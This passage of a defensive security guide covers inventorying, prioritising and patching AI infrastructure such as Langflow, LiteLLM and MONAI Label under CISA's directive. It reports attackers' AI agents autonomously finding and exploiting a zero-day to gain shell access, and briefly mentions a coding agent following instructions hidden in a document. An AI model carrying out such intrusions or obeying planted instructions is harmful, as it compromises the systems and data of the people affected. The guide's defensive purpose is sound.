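A match in the component list shows only that an asset may be vulnerable. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-48710* rates the impact as low for several of the company's own products that contain Starlette. One uses it only through a client library and accepts no requests. Others are behind proxies and don't base login decisions on the path. The team therefore has to combine the component list with the exposure field and ask each owner how the application checks logins.

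This also explains much of the disagreement over severity. The flaw scores 6.5 out of 10 as a fault in the library, while its discoverers call it critical because of what it allows in products built on the library. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026) lists a related login bypass in vLLM with a score of 9.1, fixed in vLLM 0.22.0. A team should search for both identifiers, since updating Starlette may not update vLLM. The combination of versions can also matter, as Open Source For You reports that researchers combined the Starlette flaw with a LiteLLM flaw that normally requires a login, and could then run commands without logging in.

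Attackers have used the Starlette flaw. According to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026), it entered the KEV catalogue on 2 September, with a federal deadline of 16 September. Some owners may have no update to install. Chainguard's *CGA-vm59-7cwh-783r* describes an application, Keep, that stops working properly with the fixed Starlette because the upgrade also requires a newer version of another library. The record should state what prevents the update, or every scan will report the same match with no explanation.

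### Inventories required by law or policy

Organisations may already keep a separate list of their AI systems for legal or policy reasons. These lists help identify who owns each system and what it is for, but they rarely contain the details a security team needs to find a vulnerable server.

| Inventory | What an entry describes | Who keeps it | What security still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal AI use-case inventory | a use of AI, such as detecting loan fraud | most federal agencies | servers, versions and keys |
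| EU AI Act registration and documentation | a high-risk AI system | mainly the system's provider | AI outside the high-risk categories |
| ISO/IEC 42001 resource documentation | the data, tools and computing behind an AI system | organisations that adopt this voluntary standard | unapproved tools and anything outside the chosen scope |

A single use case, such as detecting loan fraud, may require three assets (a model server, a database and a vendor's product), while one n8n server may support a dozen use cases. An asset record can list the identifiers of the use cases the asset supports, so that the compliance and security teams do not ask owners for the same information twice.

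The US requirement has the longest record of outside audits. FedScoop reports that the requirement was developed in 2020 and that a 2022 law, the Advancing American AI Act, made annual public inventories compulsory. GAO, the audit office that reports to Congress, notes in its work on generative AI that the Department of Defense is exempt.

GAO examined 20 agencies' AI inventories for the 2022 fiscal year and found that only five had complete information for every use case. The other 15 had missing or inaccurate entries, and two agencies had listed uses that they later decided were not AI. Agencies have had several years to improve since then. The audit dealt mainly with the quality of the entries, so it gives little idea of how many uses the agencies had left out.

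A 2026 audit found that the Small Business Administration (SBA) published no AI inventory for 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. Its first inventory, released in March 2026, listed seven uses, and officials said all of them were far from full implementation. ExecutiveGov adds that the agency had an internal list in 2024 but did not publish it, citing staff turnover and a lack of documentation. That same year, a senator asked why the agency had not reported AI that it had publicly acknowledged using to detect fraud in loan programmes.

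A company can check its inventory for errors by picking 20 records at random and confirming that each describes a real system correctly, much as GAO checked agencies' entries. To check for omissions, it should then pick 20 AI systems at random from sources that were not used to build the inventory, such as expense claims or a fresh scan, and see whether each has a record. Even if all 20 do, up to about 14% of the systems those sources can reveal might still be missing from the inventory, at 95% confidence.

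## Deciding which exposures to deal with first

A new inventory usually turns up more problems than a security team can fix in a week, so the team has to choose which to fix first. If it chooses badly, staff may spend that week updating machines nobody is attacking while a server with an exploited flaw stays exposed.

### What a severity score leaves out

Many teams start with the flaws that have the highest CVSS scores. The arithmetic behind a score shows why this ranks badly. MONAI Label, an open-source server for labelling medical scans, has a flaw that Intruder's *CVE-2026-133968* (2026) lists at 9.8 out of 10. An attacker can use the flaw over a network, without special conditions, without an account and without a user's help. CVSS version 3.1 gives each of these four facts a number and multiplies them by a constant:

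8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.9

The rest of the score measures harm. An attacker could read the server's data, change it or shut the server down, and each of these counts as 0.56:

6.42 × (1 − (1 − 0.56)³) = 5.9

Together they make 9.8. Neither calculation depends on whether anyone has exploited the flaw, whether a particular server faces the internet, or what that server holds. A copy of MONAI Label on a disconnected laptop scores the same as one on a hospital's public address. CVSS has optional adjustments for these factors, but each organisation has to work out its own, and the scores in scanner reports generally omit them.

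A low score can also mislead. The flaw in the Starlette library scores 6.5, below the CVSS threshold of 7.0 for a high rating. A team that fixed all its high-scoring flaws first would have delayed fixing this one, even though attackers were using it by September 2026.

### Evidence of exploitation, and predictions of it

The KEV catalogue supplies one of the missing facts. CISA adds a flaw only if it has a CVE, reliable evidence that attackers have used it, and a clear remedy. *BOD 22-01*, the CISA directive that set up the catalogue, contrasts it with the National Vulnerability Database, which tries to list every publicly known flaw and already held more than 160,000. The catalogue contains only a small fraction of those flaws.

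A CISA listing is a strong reason to act, but a flaw's absence from the list offers little reassurance, because CISA has to learn of an attack before it can list the flaw. Garrity writes in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines* that evidence of exploitation is often available days, months or even years before a listing. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells access to a rival catalogue.

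The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) covers flaws that nobody is known to have exploited yet. It estimates the probability that someone will exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days, using a statistical model with features such as the flaw's age, the product and whether attack code is public. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, publishes the estimates daily for each CVE.

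Suppose a company has 200 flaws with CVSS scores above 9. According to EPSS, ten of them each have a 20% probability of being exploited in the next month, and the other 190 each have a probability of 0.5%. On average, attackers would exploit 10 × 0.2 + 190 × 0.005 = 2.95 of the flaws that month. Fixing those ten first would deal with two of the 2.95, or about 68%, compared with about 5% for ten chosen at random.

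An EPSS score is the chance that someone will exploit a flaw anywhere, not the chance of an attack on a particular company. The EPSS model is trained on recorded attacks, so it may underrate flaws in new kinds of product, such as agents, that few sensors cover. If a flaw is already in the KEV catalogue, a low EPSS score is no reason to delay the fix.

### CISA's four questions

CISA issued BOD 26-04 on 10 June 2026. It combines evidence of exploitation with facts about the flaw and the machine, and uses neither CVSS nor EPSS. Agencies answer four questions about each flaw on each asset:

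- Is the asset publicly exposed? It is if strangers or other untrusted parties can reach it over a public network, wherever the machine stands.
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
- Can an attacker automate the attack? The answer is yes if software can reliably find targets, prepare the attack, deliver it and trigger the flaw.
- Does the attacker gain partial or total control? Total control means controlling everything the vulnerable software does, or seeing all the information on the system.

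The deadlines below come from CERT/CC's guide to the directive, *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE*. CERT/CC is a vulnerability-coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. "Check" means the agency must also look for signs that an attacker has already broken in.

| | Partial control, not automatable | Partial control, automatable | Total control, not automatable | Total control, automatable |
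|---|---|---|---|---|
| In KEV, exposed | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days + check | 3 days + check |
| In KEV, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days + check |
| Not in KEV, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Not in KEV, not exposed | next upgrade | 60 days | next upgrade | 60 days |

"Next upgrade" means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild of the machine, which could be a year or more away.

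A KEV listing makes the most difference, because it either shortens the deadline or adds the check, whatever the answers to the other three questions. Exposure shortens the deadline in six of the eight possible cases, and it is the only one of the four answers the asset's owner can change. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* notes that taking a system off the internet can change its deadline. For a flaw that nobody has exploited but that allows an automated takeover, the agency would then have 60 days instead of three. Taking the system offline makes no difference once the same flaw is in the KEV catalogue, which seems right because an intruder may already be inside.

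The deadlines in CISA's guidance on the check run from when the flaw enters the catalogue. Within two hours, the agency should work out whether the case requires a check and, if so, call in a response team. During the rest of the first day, staff copy evidence that would disappear if the machine lost power, such as the contents of its memory, then install the patch and start to contain any intrusion. They analyse the evidence on the second day and finish a report on the third. Copying the evidence before patching is especially important for AI tools that run in containers, because an update normally replaces the old container and deletes whatever an intruder left in it.

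Agencies need to know which assets are exposed before they can apply the table, so the directive also requires them to continuously identify and tag every asset that outsiders can reach. Agencies that don't report automatically to CISA's monitoring programme must send it this information every seven days, according to IANS Research's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026). CISA (2026) also wants agencies to confirm their exposed addresses and domain names every quarter. In a company's inventory, the exposure field can serve as the tag, as long as it is updated whenever the firewall changes. If someone opens a port and the field still reads "internal", the team may think it has 60 days to act when the table allows only three.

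### Whom the directive binds

The directive applies to US federal civilian agencies, which must meet its deadlines from 7 December 2026. It does not apply to national security systems or to certain military and intelligence systems. It binds contractors only if their contracts require it, though agencies have to review those contracts. CISA encourages everyone else to follow the same approach, and AFCEA, a defence-technology association, reports that CISA singled out state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure.

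Many cloud vendors will have to follow similar rules anyway, because FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, is making its own version compulsory on the same date. Vendors that aren't ready can keep their certification until 7 March 2027 under a corrective plan, and will then lose it. A private company that buys AI from a certified vendor may benefit too, unless the vendor runs a separate version of its product for the government.

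### How realistic the deadlines are

The law firm Wiley, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and worries that people will take them as a standard for every organisation. Past performance supports the view that the deadlines are hard to meet. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* quotes CISA officials citing Verizon's finding that organisations fully fixed only 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a full fix was 43 days, about 14 times the shortest deadline.

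CISA expects agencies to make time for urgent fixes by postponing other work. At one large agency it analysed, only 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group, and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA and now works for the asset-discovery firm runZero, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. Both could be right, because an agency with 50,000 open flaws would have 500 in the three-day group even if the share were only 1%. CISA had already set three-day deadlines for 31 catalogue entries when runZero counted them in June.

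A team that looks after AI tools should expect a larger share than 1%, because many of these tools face the internet, accept requests without a login and run code as part of their normal operation. A flaw in such a tool can easily be exposed, automatable and able to give an attacker total control, so the three-day deadline applies even if nobody has exploited the flaw yet.

The answers to the questions about automation and control may be missing for some CVEs. CISA says it publishes them for every CVE, but Garrity counted ratings for only 45.8% of CVEs when the directive came out. VulnCheck benefits from pointing out this gap because it sells ratings with wider coverage. Some of the unrated CVEs may predate CISA's rating programme, which is only a few years old. An organisation still has to decide what to do about an unrated flaw.

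FedRAMP tells vendors to assume that an attack can be automated unless they have evidence that it can't. If agencies made the same assumption about every flaw, nothing could wait for the next upgrade, because both "next upgrade" cells in the table are for flaws that attackers can't automate. The 60% of flaws that CISA's example agency could have deferred would all be due within 60 days, which would use up the time that the directive is meant to free. The cautious assumption still seems sensible for AI tools, because there are fewer of them than laptops and office programs.

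### Four AI assets under the directive

Suppose a company follows the directive voluntarily and has four AI assets with problems.

The company's Langflow server faces the internet and has a flaw, listed in the KEV catalogue, that lets a stranger run code on it, as several earlier Langflow flaws did. All four answers make this urgent, so the company has three days to fix the flaw and must check whether anyone has already broken in.

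A LiteLLM gateway on the internal network has a serious flaw that allows an automated takeover. The gateway isn't exposed and the flaw isn't in the catalogue, so the deadline is 60 days.

An Ollama server is up to date and has no known flaw, but anyone on the internet can use it without logging in. The company's website also has a vendor-run chatbot with a token that can read the whole customer database. The vendor has announced no flaw.

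The table has no deadline for the Ollama server or the chatbot, because three of the four questions are about a particular CVE and neither asset has one. The tagging duty would at least mark the Ollama server as exposed, but probably not the chatbot, which runs on the vendor's machines. Yet the thieves who took Drift's tokens didn't need a flaw in their victims' software, and a stranger can run a model on an open Ollama server without exploiting one.

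### Ranking by reach, credentials and actions

An organisation can rank all four assets in a single list using three facts already in its inventory: who can reach each asset, which credentials it holds, and what someone who controlled it could do.

| Asset | Directive's deadline | Who can reach it | Credentials held | What an attacker could do | Suggested order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow server | 3 days + check | anyone | keys to connected applications | run code, act in those applications | 1 |
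| Vendor chatbot | none | anyone who breaks into the vendor | customer-database token | copy every customer record | 2 |
| LiteLLM gateway | 60 days | anyone on the internal network | keys for five model providers | spend money, read staff's prompts | 3 |
| Ollama server | none | anyone | none | use or delete its models | 4 |

The Langflow server stays first because attackers are known to use its flaw. Putting the chatbot above the gateway is more debatable. Suppose losing the customer database would cost the company £2 million, while stolen gateway keys would cost £100,000 because the providers cap monthly spending. The gateway should then come before the chatbot only if a break-in there is more than 20 times as likely as the loss of the database. It could be, if thousands of people and programs can reach the gateway, because the company knows of a serious flaw in the gateway and of none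 at the vendor. If that flaw entered the KEV catalogue, the gateway would also have a three-day deadline and should move to second.

The Ollama server comes last only if it holds no credentials, unlike the servers Marr found forwarding requests to paid commercial models. It would also rank higher if it shares a machine with something more valuable or runs a model that the company trained on private data.

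Staff can start work in a different order from this ranking, because some fixes take minutes. Closing the Ollama server's port is one of them, and it shouldn't wait a week behind three higher-ranked assets. Cutting the chatbot's token down to the records it needs might take an afternoon. The gateway takes longest, because a bad update could break every application that sends requests through it. A sensible first day would include taking the Langflow server off the internet and copying the evidence on it, closing the Ollama port, and asking the vendor which permissions the chatbot needs.

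### Attacks on LiteLLM gateways

A gateway needs more attention than its technical rating suggests. Attackers have targeted more than one flaw in LiteLLM, including CVE-2026-42208, the database flaw of April 2026. Agile Brand Guide's *Zenity Labs Reveals How Attackers are Weaponizing Enterprise AI Infrastructure* describes a highly coordinated campaign against another, CVE-2026-35029, in LiteLLM's administration endpoint. The developer, BerriAI, has since patched that flaw.

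Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, observed the campaign through decoys built to look like companies' AI systems. The decoys recorded thousands of varied attempts, including theft of computing power, but they can't show how often such attempts succeed against real companies. They are also exposed on purpose, so they are weaker evidence of the risk to a gateway on an internal network. To reach that gateway, an attacker would first need a way in, such as a stolen laptop or a coding agent that follows instructions hidden in a document. But companies have plenty of laptops and agents, and a gateway is one of the first places an intruder would look for keys.

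The directive's idea of control fits gateways poorly because it covers only the vulnerable software. Suppose a flaw lets an attacker read the stored provider keys but nothing else. An assessor could reasonably call this partial control, since the attacker doesn't control the gateway or see everything on it. But the keys work at every provider behind the gateway. With that rating, the directive allows the company to wait until the next upgrade if the gateway is internal and the flaw is unexploited and hard to automate.

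Counting any flaw that reveals stored keys as total control would fix this for exposed gateways, because an automatable flaw that nobody has exploited would then be due in three days instead of 14. It would not help with an internal gateway, where the table gives partial and total control the same deadline unless the flaw is both automatable and in the catalogue. The company has to set its own deadline there, and 14 days seems reasonable for any internal gateway or workflow builder that holds keys to several other systems.

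Whether an asset is "publicly exposed" can also depend on the flaw. A public chat page may pass customers' text to an internal gateway that they can't connect to directly. If an attacker can trigger a flaw through the text of a prompt, the gateway is as exposed as the chat page, but it is less exposed if the flaw is in its login. So the team may need to assess exposure separately for each flaw, which a single tag on the asset doesn't allow.

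### The attack on MONAI Label

In September 2026 an attacker broke into a university server through the MONAI Label flaw, which had no CVE at the time. Amazon's security staff published an account on 20 November. *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the attacker gave AI agents the addresses of servers at East Asian universities and a single instruction, "obtain shell access", meaning the ability to run commands on a machine. The agents ran on Cairn, an open-source framework for testing an organisation's own defences. Amazon could read the whole history because the attacker had left the Cairn server open to the internet without a login. Amazon has moderate confidence that the attacker has links to China.

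Most of the campaign failed. The agents spent 16 hours and 148 steps on one target. *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* (Greig, 2026) reports that they spent more than six hours on another, trying over 30,000 username and password combinations. But in MONAI Label they found an upload feature that did not properly check where it saved files, and about 11 minutes after they began mapping the application, they could write files elsewhere on the server.

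Reed (2026), in *SecBlog Weekly 013*, points out that full control of the server came in a later session, not within the 11 minutes some headlines reported. Reed notes that Amazon did not name the product, and identifies it as MONAI Label from a notice its maintainers posted on GitHub. Amazon has high confidence that the flaw was a zero-day, one that attackers use before the software's developers know about it, because Amazon found no earlier mention of the flaw.

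The CVE appeared on 20 November, 71 days after Amazon found the attacker's server. CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalogue on 23 November and gave agencies until Thanksgiving, 26 November, to address it. The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) reported that no patched release existed. Intruder lists version 0.8.6 as fixed, so a release probably followed soon after, but Intruder's summary is machine-written, so an owner should confirm this with the project. Wiley had noted in June that CISA's guidance doesn't deal with flaws that attackers exploit before CISA catalogues them, or with flaws that have no patch.

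A ranking based on CVEs would therefore have given this server no deadline in September. But its owner could have known that MONAI Label runs without a login by default, as Faisal (2026) explains in *AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical Imaging Software*, and that this copy was reachable from the internet. Those two facts, recorded in an inventory, would have been reason enough to put the server behind a login or on a private network. Either step would probably have stopped these agents, because the flaw was in a feature they could use without an account, and they failed at the server where they needed a password.

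This is one campaign by one attacker, and Amazon saw it only because the attacker was careless. One success among a few targets is weak evidence of how often such agents succeed. The incident does show that an attacker no longer needs a published flaw, or much skill, to try many exposed servers at once. It also weakens the directive's distinction between attacks that software can automate and attacks that need a person, since the agents chose each step themselves.

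### If every exposed asset is urgent

The obvious objection to this reasoning is that it would make every exposed program a top priority, since any of them might have an unknown flaw. A company with 200 public services would have 200 top priorities, and its staff could spend the week on flaws that may not exist instead of fixing the known flaw in the Langflow server.

The objection holds for known, exploited flaws, which should still come first, but it is weaker for the rest. If none of the 200 services has a known flaw, the company can do little better than guess how likely each one is to have one, so it should rank them mostly by the harm a break-in would cause. Suppose 50 of the services can be used without a login, and 12 of those hold credentials or can run code. The urgent list then has 12 entries, which a small team can handle.

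Much of this work also takes less effort than patching. The owner of each of the 12 has to say whether it needs to be public. If it doesn't, closing the port stops outsiders from exploiting its flaws, and the team doesn't have to find out what those flaws are. MONAI Label usually wouldn't need to be public, since the people who label a hospital's or university's scans can connect through a private network.

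Some services have to stay public. A company can't put a customer-service chatbot behind a staff login, and ranking its risk won't make it less exposed. But the company can give the chatbot a token that reads one customer's orders at a time instead of the whole database.

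## Patching AI tools, and what to do when there is no patch

Attackers used or tried to use at least 13 flaws in Langflow during 2025 and 2026. *Same Target, Different Playbooks* (Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity) lists 12 of them, and *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reported attacks on another in September. Updating promptly would have stopped some of these attacks, but for one of the worst flaws, no finished release contained a fix until almost four weeks after the attacks began.

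### Langflow's exploited flaws

By August 2026, CISA had added six Langflow flaws to the KEV catalogue. The table covers five of them, plus another that attackers have exploited but was still not in the catalogue at the end of October. Reiter and colleagues also give the date when VulnCheck, their employer, added each flaw to its rival catalogue, which is a rough guide to when attacks began.

| Flaw | Made public | VulnCheck listing | CISA listing | Federal deadline | Fixed in |
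|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | 7 April 2025 | 12 April 2025 | 5 May 2025 | 26 May 2025 | 1.3.0 |
| CVE-2025-34291 | 5 December 2025 | 23 January 2026 | 21 May 2026 | 4 June 2026 | after 1.6.9 |
| CVE-2026-0770 | by 14 February 2026 | 14 February 2026 | 21 July 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 1.9.0 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | 17 March 2026 | 19 March 2026 | 25 March 2026 | 8 April 2026 | 1.9.0 |
| CVE-2026-33497 | 20 March 2026 | 11 August 2026 | none | none | 1.7.1 |
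| CVE-2026-9198 | by 4 August 2026 | 4 August 2026 | 4 August 2026 | 7 August 2026 | after 1.10.0 |

The sixth KEV entry, CVE-2026-55255, joined VulnCheck's list on 26 June and CISA's on 7 July.

The federal deadlines have become much shorter. Agencies had three weeks to fix the first flaw (Intruder, *CVE-2025-3248*, 2025), two weeks to fix the next (US National Vulnerability Database, *CVE-2025-34291 Detail*), and three days to fix the one CISA listed in August (Paganini, *U.S. CISA adds Langflow, Apache Tomcat, and N-able N-central flaws*, 2026).

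A short deadline helps less if CISA lists the flaw late. CVE-2026-0770 also had a three-day deadline, but CISA listed it 157 days after VulnCheck did. Across the six KEV entries, the gap between the two listing dates ranged from 0 to 157 days, with a median of 17. VulnCheck benefits from appearing faster than CISA, and the two may require different evidence.

Owners who updated regularly were already safe from at least two of the flaws when CISA listed them. SOCRadar's *CVE-2026-0770* quotes a post that names version 1.9.0, released three months before the listing, as the fix for that flaw. Any release from April onwards would also have fixed CVE-2025-34291, which CISA listed in May.

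### The flaw attacked within 20 hours

CVE-2026-33017 was in a feature that lets visitors run a published workflow without an account. The feature also accepted code from visitors and ran it on the server. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) dates the public advisory to 20:05 UTC on 17 March and the first attack on its decoy servers to 16:04 the next day. Nobody had published attack code, but the advisory contained enough detail for attackers to write their own.

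| Event | Date in 2026 | Time since the advisory |
|---|---|---|
| First attack seen by Sysdig | 18 March | 20 hours |
| Three-day deadline, counted from the advisory | 20 March | 3 days |
| CISA lists the flaw | 25 March | 8 days |
| Three-day deadline, counted from the listing | 28 March | 11 days |
| Actual federal deadline | 8 April | 22 days |
| Langflow announces version 1.9 | 13 April | 27 days |

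An agency that met a three-day deadline counted from the advisory could still have left its server open to attack for more than two days. If the three days were counted from the KEV listing, the server would have been open for about ten days. No finished release would have been available to install by either deadline, so the only quick protection was to block access to the server or the faulty feature, or to stop using Langflow.

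Twenty hours was unusually fast for Langflow. Judging by VulnCheck's listings, attackers took about five days to start exploiting CVE-2025-3248, seven weeks for CVE-2025-34291 and almost five months for CVE-2026-33497. A server's owner can't know on the first day how soon attackers will exploit a new flaw, but one that needs no login and only one request is a good candidate for a fast attack.

### Fixes that did not fix the flaw

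While they waited for version 1.9, many Langflow owners probably thought they had already patched. The release notes for 1.8.2 mentioned a fix, and both the National Vulnerability Database and GitHub's advisory database listed that version as safe. The maintainers' own advisory named 1.9.0 as the fix, but that version did not exist yet. Engelberg and Ouzan (2026), in *Langflow CVE-2026-33017*, showed that 1.8.2 was still vulnerable by running the public attack code against their own copies. The attack worked on both the Python package and the official container image.

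The maintainers quickly corrected the range of affected versions in GitHub's database after the report, but other records could still have misled a scanner. The description in NVD's *CVE-2026-33017* identifies every version before 1.9.0 as vulnerable, but the machine-readable list in the same record, which scanners normally use, included finished releases only up to 1.8.2. Langflow had also released 1.8.4, and the release notes in NewReleases' *github langflow-ai/langflow 1.8.4* include no security fix. A scanner that relied on the list could have reported a server running 1.8.4 as safe.

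A similar problem arose on 22 October, when Langflow released versions 1.12.8 and 1.13.0. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) explains that only 1.13.0 fixed two new critical flaws. IBM, which handles Langflow's vulnerability reports, announced the flaws six days after the release. Owners who prefer small updates might well have chosen 1.12.8, and IBM offered no workaround for anyone who couldn't move to 1.13.0.

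IBM traced one of the flaws in that bulletin to an incomplete fix for automatic login. With this setting on, Langflow signs in every visitor as an administrator without asking for a password. It was still on by default in 1.12.8, although it is meant only for development environments, according to a comment in the code. Version 1.13 turns it off. As of 30 October neither critical flaw was in the KEV catalogue, but a public testing tool could already bypass the login and list a server's tools.

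### How far behind exposed servers run

Censys's scan of n8n gives the best measurement of how old exposed AI software is. Hinton reports that, of the servers whose version could be read, 76% had at least one flaw that scored 9.0 or more and became public between December 2025 and May 2026. Leaving out flaws that only work with particular settings lowers the figure to 75.9%.

The share depends on what happens to the 11% of servers whose version Censys couldn't read:

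| Servers included | With a critical flaw | Share |
|---|---|---|
| about 101,400 with a readable version | 76,991 | 76% |
| all 113,926, if none of the unreadable ones has such a flaw | 76,991 | 68% |
| all 113,926, if every unreadable one does | about 89,500 | 79% |

"Three in four exposed n8n servers" is therefore a fair summary, though it applies only to servers whose version could be read. Like Black Kite's ratings, the figure is based on version matches, not confirmed flaws.

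The median n8n server was about four months behind the latest release. That gap covered 103 releases, because n8n published roughly six a week. Four months is a long delay for a product in which researchers found more than 80 flaws in about nine months, or one every three to four days.

Owners can upgrade much faster when they have a reason to. Censys also followed Cleo, a commercial product for transferring files between companies. Before late October 2024, a median of 1.9% of the Cleo servers that Censys saw in two consecutive months had upgraded between them. At that rate, half would take about three years to upgrade. After Cleo disclosed a critical flaw, the rate rose to 38.4%, fast enough for half to upgrade in about six weeks. A second fix and reports of attacks followed, and 63% upgraded by January.

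Those figures probably understate the response, because the count would miss any server its owner took offline. The comparison with n8n is also imperfect. Cleo sells to companies, which may have support contracts and staff who receive its warnings, while many n8n users download the software for free. Users of n8n also had a new flaw to deal with twice a week, so they were unlikely to react to every one as Cleo's customers did to their single alarming flaw.

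Some owners never react. Over two and a half years, the share of servers on the oldest versions of Cleo and three other products changed by about one percentage point or less. A company with a server that old probably needs to find out whether anyone still uses it before asking for an upgrade.

### Why AI tools fall behind

Few teams can test six n8n releases a week. Langflow releases new versions less often, but keeping up is still demanding. *Release updates* dates version 1.9.1 to 24 April, eleven days after the 1.9 announcement, and by late October Langflow had reached 1.13. Most releases contain new features and small repairs, so a team usually loses little by skipping them. But the team then has to notice when a release contains an important fix, and the further behind it is, the more changes it has to accept to get that fix.

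Pinning packages protects a team from malicious releases, but it also keeps old flaws in place until someone changes the pins. Changing one pin may require other changes. The application Keep, for example, stopped working properly with the fixed version of Starlette.

Model servers that run on graphics processors can also be harder to patch because of their drivers. A new release may need a newer version of the library that runs calculations on the processor, which may in turn need a newer driver. All the containers on a machine share its driver, so updating one model server can mean stopping every other job on an expensive machine, including a training run that has been going for days. The security team should find out which driver each planned release needs before there is an emergency.

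Custom add-ons also make owners cautious about updating. According to Langflow's *release notes*, its container images now use Python 3.14, and some optional integrations are not yet available for that version. A workflow that depends on one of them could stop working when its owner updates Langflow only to close a security hole.

All this assumes that somebody is responsible for the tool. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) observes that Langflow usually belongs to developers and often starts as an internal prototype that later becomes reachable from the internet. The developer may have moved to another project by then. The person named in the inventory also needs time for updates, so a manager should agree to that work when the tool goes into use.

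A company can also become responsible for patching without deciding to. The *Astra DB Serverless release notes* record that DataStax removed its hosted version of Langflow on 9 April 2026 and suggested the open-source version instead. Customers who followed that suggestion took over the patching. The latest finished release that day still had the flaw that attackers had been using since March, because version 1.9 did not come out until four days later.

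### What to do about an urgent flaw

If a company learns that it has a Langflow server older than 1.13.0 on the internet, it should complete the first two steps below within hours, since attackers may need less than a day to exploit it. The remaining steps can take longer.

1. Find every copy. The inventory gives a first list, and searches of container images and installed packages should find copies it has missed. Cal-CSIC's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability Identifed in LangFlow*, an advisory from California's cybersecurity centre, says Langflow often runs on developers' workstations and internal servers as well as in the cloud.

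2. Close off access. The simplest way is to block the port at the firewall. If staff need the tool, the team can put it on a private network or behind a proxy that checks their login before forwarding anything. Langflow's own login is not enough here, because one of the flaws bypasses it. For the flaw in March, Sysdig suggested blocking the one faulty address within Langflow or turning off public workflows. Such a narrow block keeps more of the tool working, but it won't stop attacks on a second flaw.

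3. Save the evidence, then update or rebuild. The Hacker News advises backing up the database, the secret key and uploaded files before upgrading. Owners who have relied on automatic login also need to prepare an account with a password. If they can't sign in afterwards, they should follow Langflow's recovery instructions, because deleting and reinstalling it can permanently remove their workflows.

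4. Look for a break-in. The search should go back to the day the server first became reachable, since attackers may have known about the flaw before its maintainers did. Signs include unfamiliar accounts, new scheduled tasks and connections to unknown addresses. The model providers' logs are especially useful, because an intruder on the Langflow server can't normally delete them.

5. Replace every credential the tool held. KIberblick's *Langflow* (2026), a German guide to the update, recommends treating stored keys for models and databases as stolen if the server was open to the internet. The team should cancel the old keys immediately and put new ones only on the repaired server. An intruder who still has access to the old server could simply copy the replacements.

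6. Check the result from outside and inside. An external scan should find the port closed or the login working, and an internal search should find no container still running the old version. It's worth repeating both a week later, because an automatic deployment script may have started the old version again.

An update is enough if there are no signs of a break-in. If there are, the team should rebuild the server from a clean image and check the stored data before reconnecting it, because the normal upgrade replaces the container but keeps this data. In one of VulnCheck's decoys, an attacker had left a copy of malware in the stored data.

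CVE-2026-33497 shows why the fifth step matters even after a successful update. The flaw let strangers download the secret key Langflow uses to sign login tokens. Anyone with the key can create a valid token for any account, including an administrator's. Version 1.7.1 stopped further downloads but did not invalidate keys that had already been downloaded. CrowdSec saw requests from 275 addresses in the second half of August. The requests had largely stopped by the end of the month, but CrowdSec notes that the danger may remain if the attackers had collected keys to use later.

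If the team restores the old secret key from the backup after the upgrade, anyone who stole it can get in again. A new key may leave Langflow unable to read the credentials it stored under the old one, but the team should be replacing those anyway.

A version number is normally enough to show that an update has worked, as long as the maintainers' advisory lists that version as fixed. When sources disagree, as they did about 1.8.2, the team can install the supposedly fixed version on an isolated machine and test it there. Running attack code against the live server would be riskier, and the team would learn nothing more.

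### When there is no fix to install

When a fix is on its way, as it was for Langflow in March and for MONAI Label in November, the right response depends on how long the company can do without the tool. Engelberg and Ouzan recommended replacing Langflow with one of its nightly development builds, after checking that the attack failed against it. This was reasonable for a server that had to stay in use, but development builds are less tested than finished releases, so most owners would have been safer keeping the server on a private network for a few weeks. CISA told agencies to apply the available mitigations or stop using the product.

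Other tools never get a fix because their developers have moved on. This is particularly common with research projects. Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, which was still unpatched when Oligo published its findings, may be an example. Warning signs include a year without a release and a security report left unanswered for months. Neither is conclusive, since a small, stable program may need few updates.

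If the company can do without an abandoned tool, it should remove the tool completely. The owner exports anything worth keeping and cancels the tool's keys. Then the team deletes both the running copy and the container image, so that nobody can restart the tool by accident. A tool the company can't yet replace can stay on a private network for a limited time, with as few credentials as possible and a removal date in the inventory. Engineers can also repair the code themselves, but they would then have to look out for every later flaw, which is rarely worth the effort when the tool has a maintained alternative.

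A customer can't patch a vendor's system, but it can turn off the feature or withdraw the vendor's access to its own most sensitive system until the vendor confirms that it has installed the fix and replaced its keys. This may not be right for every flaw, because cutting off a payroll supplier for a week could do more harm than a flaw the supplier fixed on the first day.

### Speed against breakage

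Two events in late 2026 illustrate the risks of patching too slowly and too quickly. On 21 October the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell. The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* that security researchers had found the flaws with the help of AI models. News of the flaws leaked early, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily restricted access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*.

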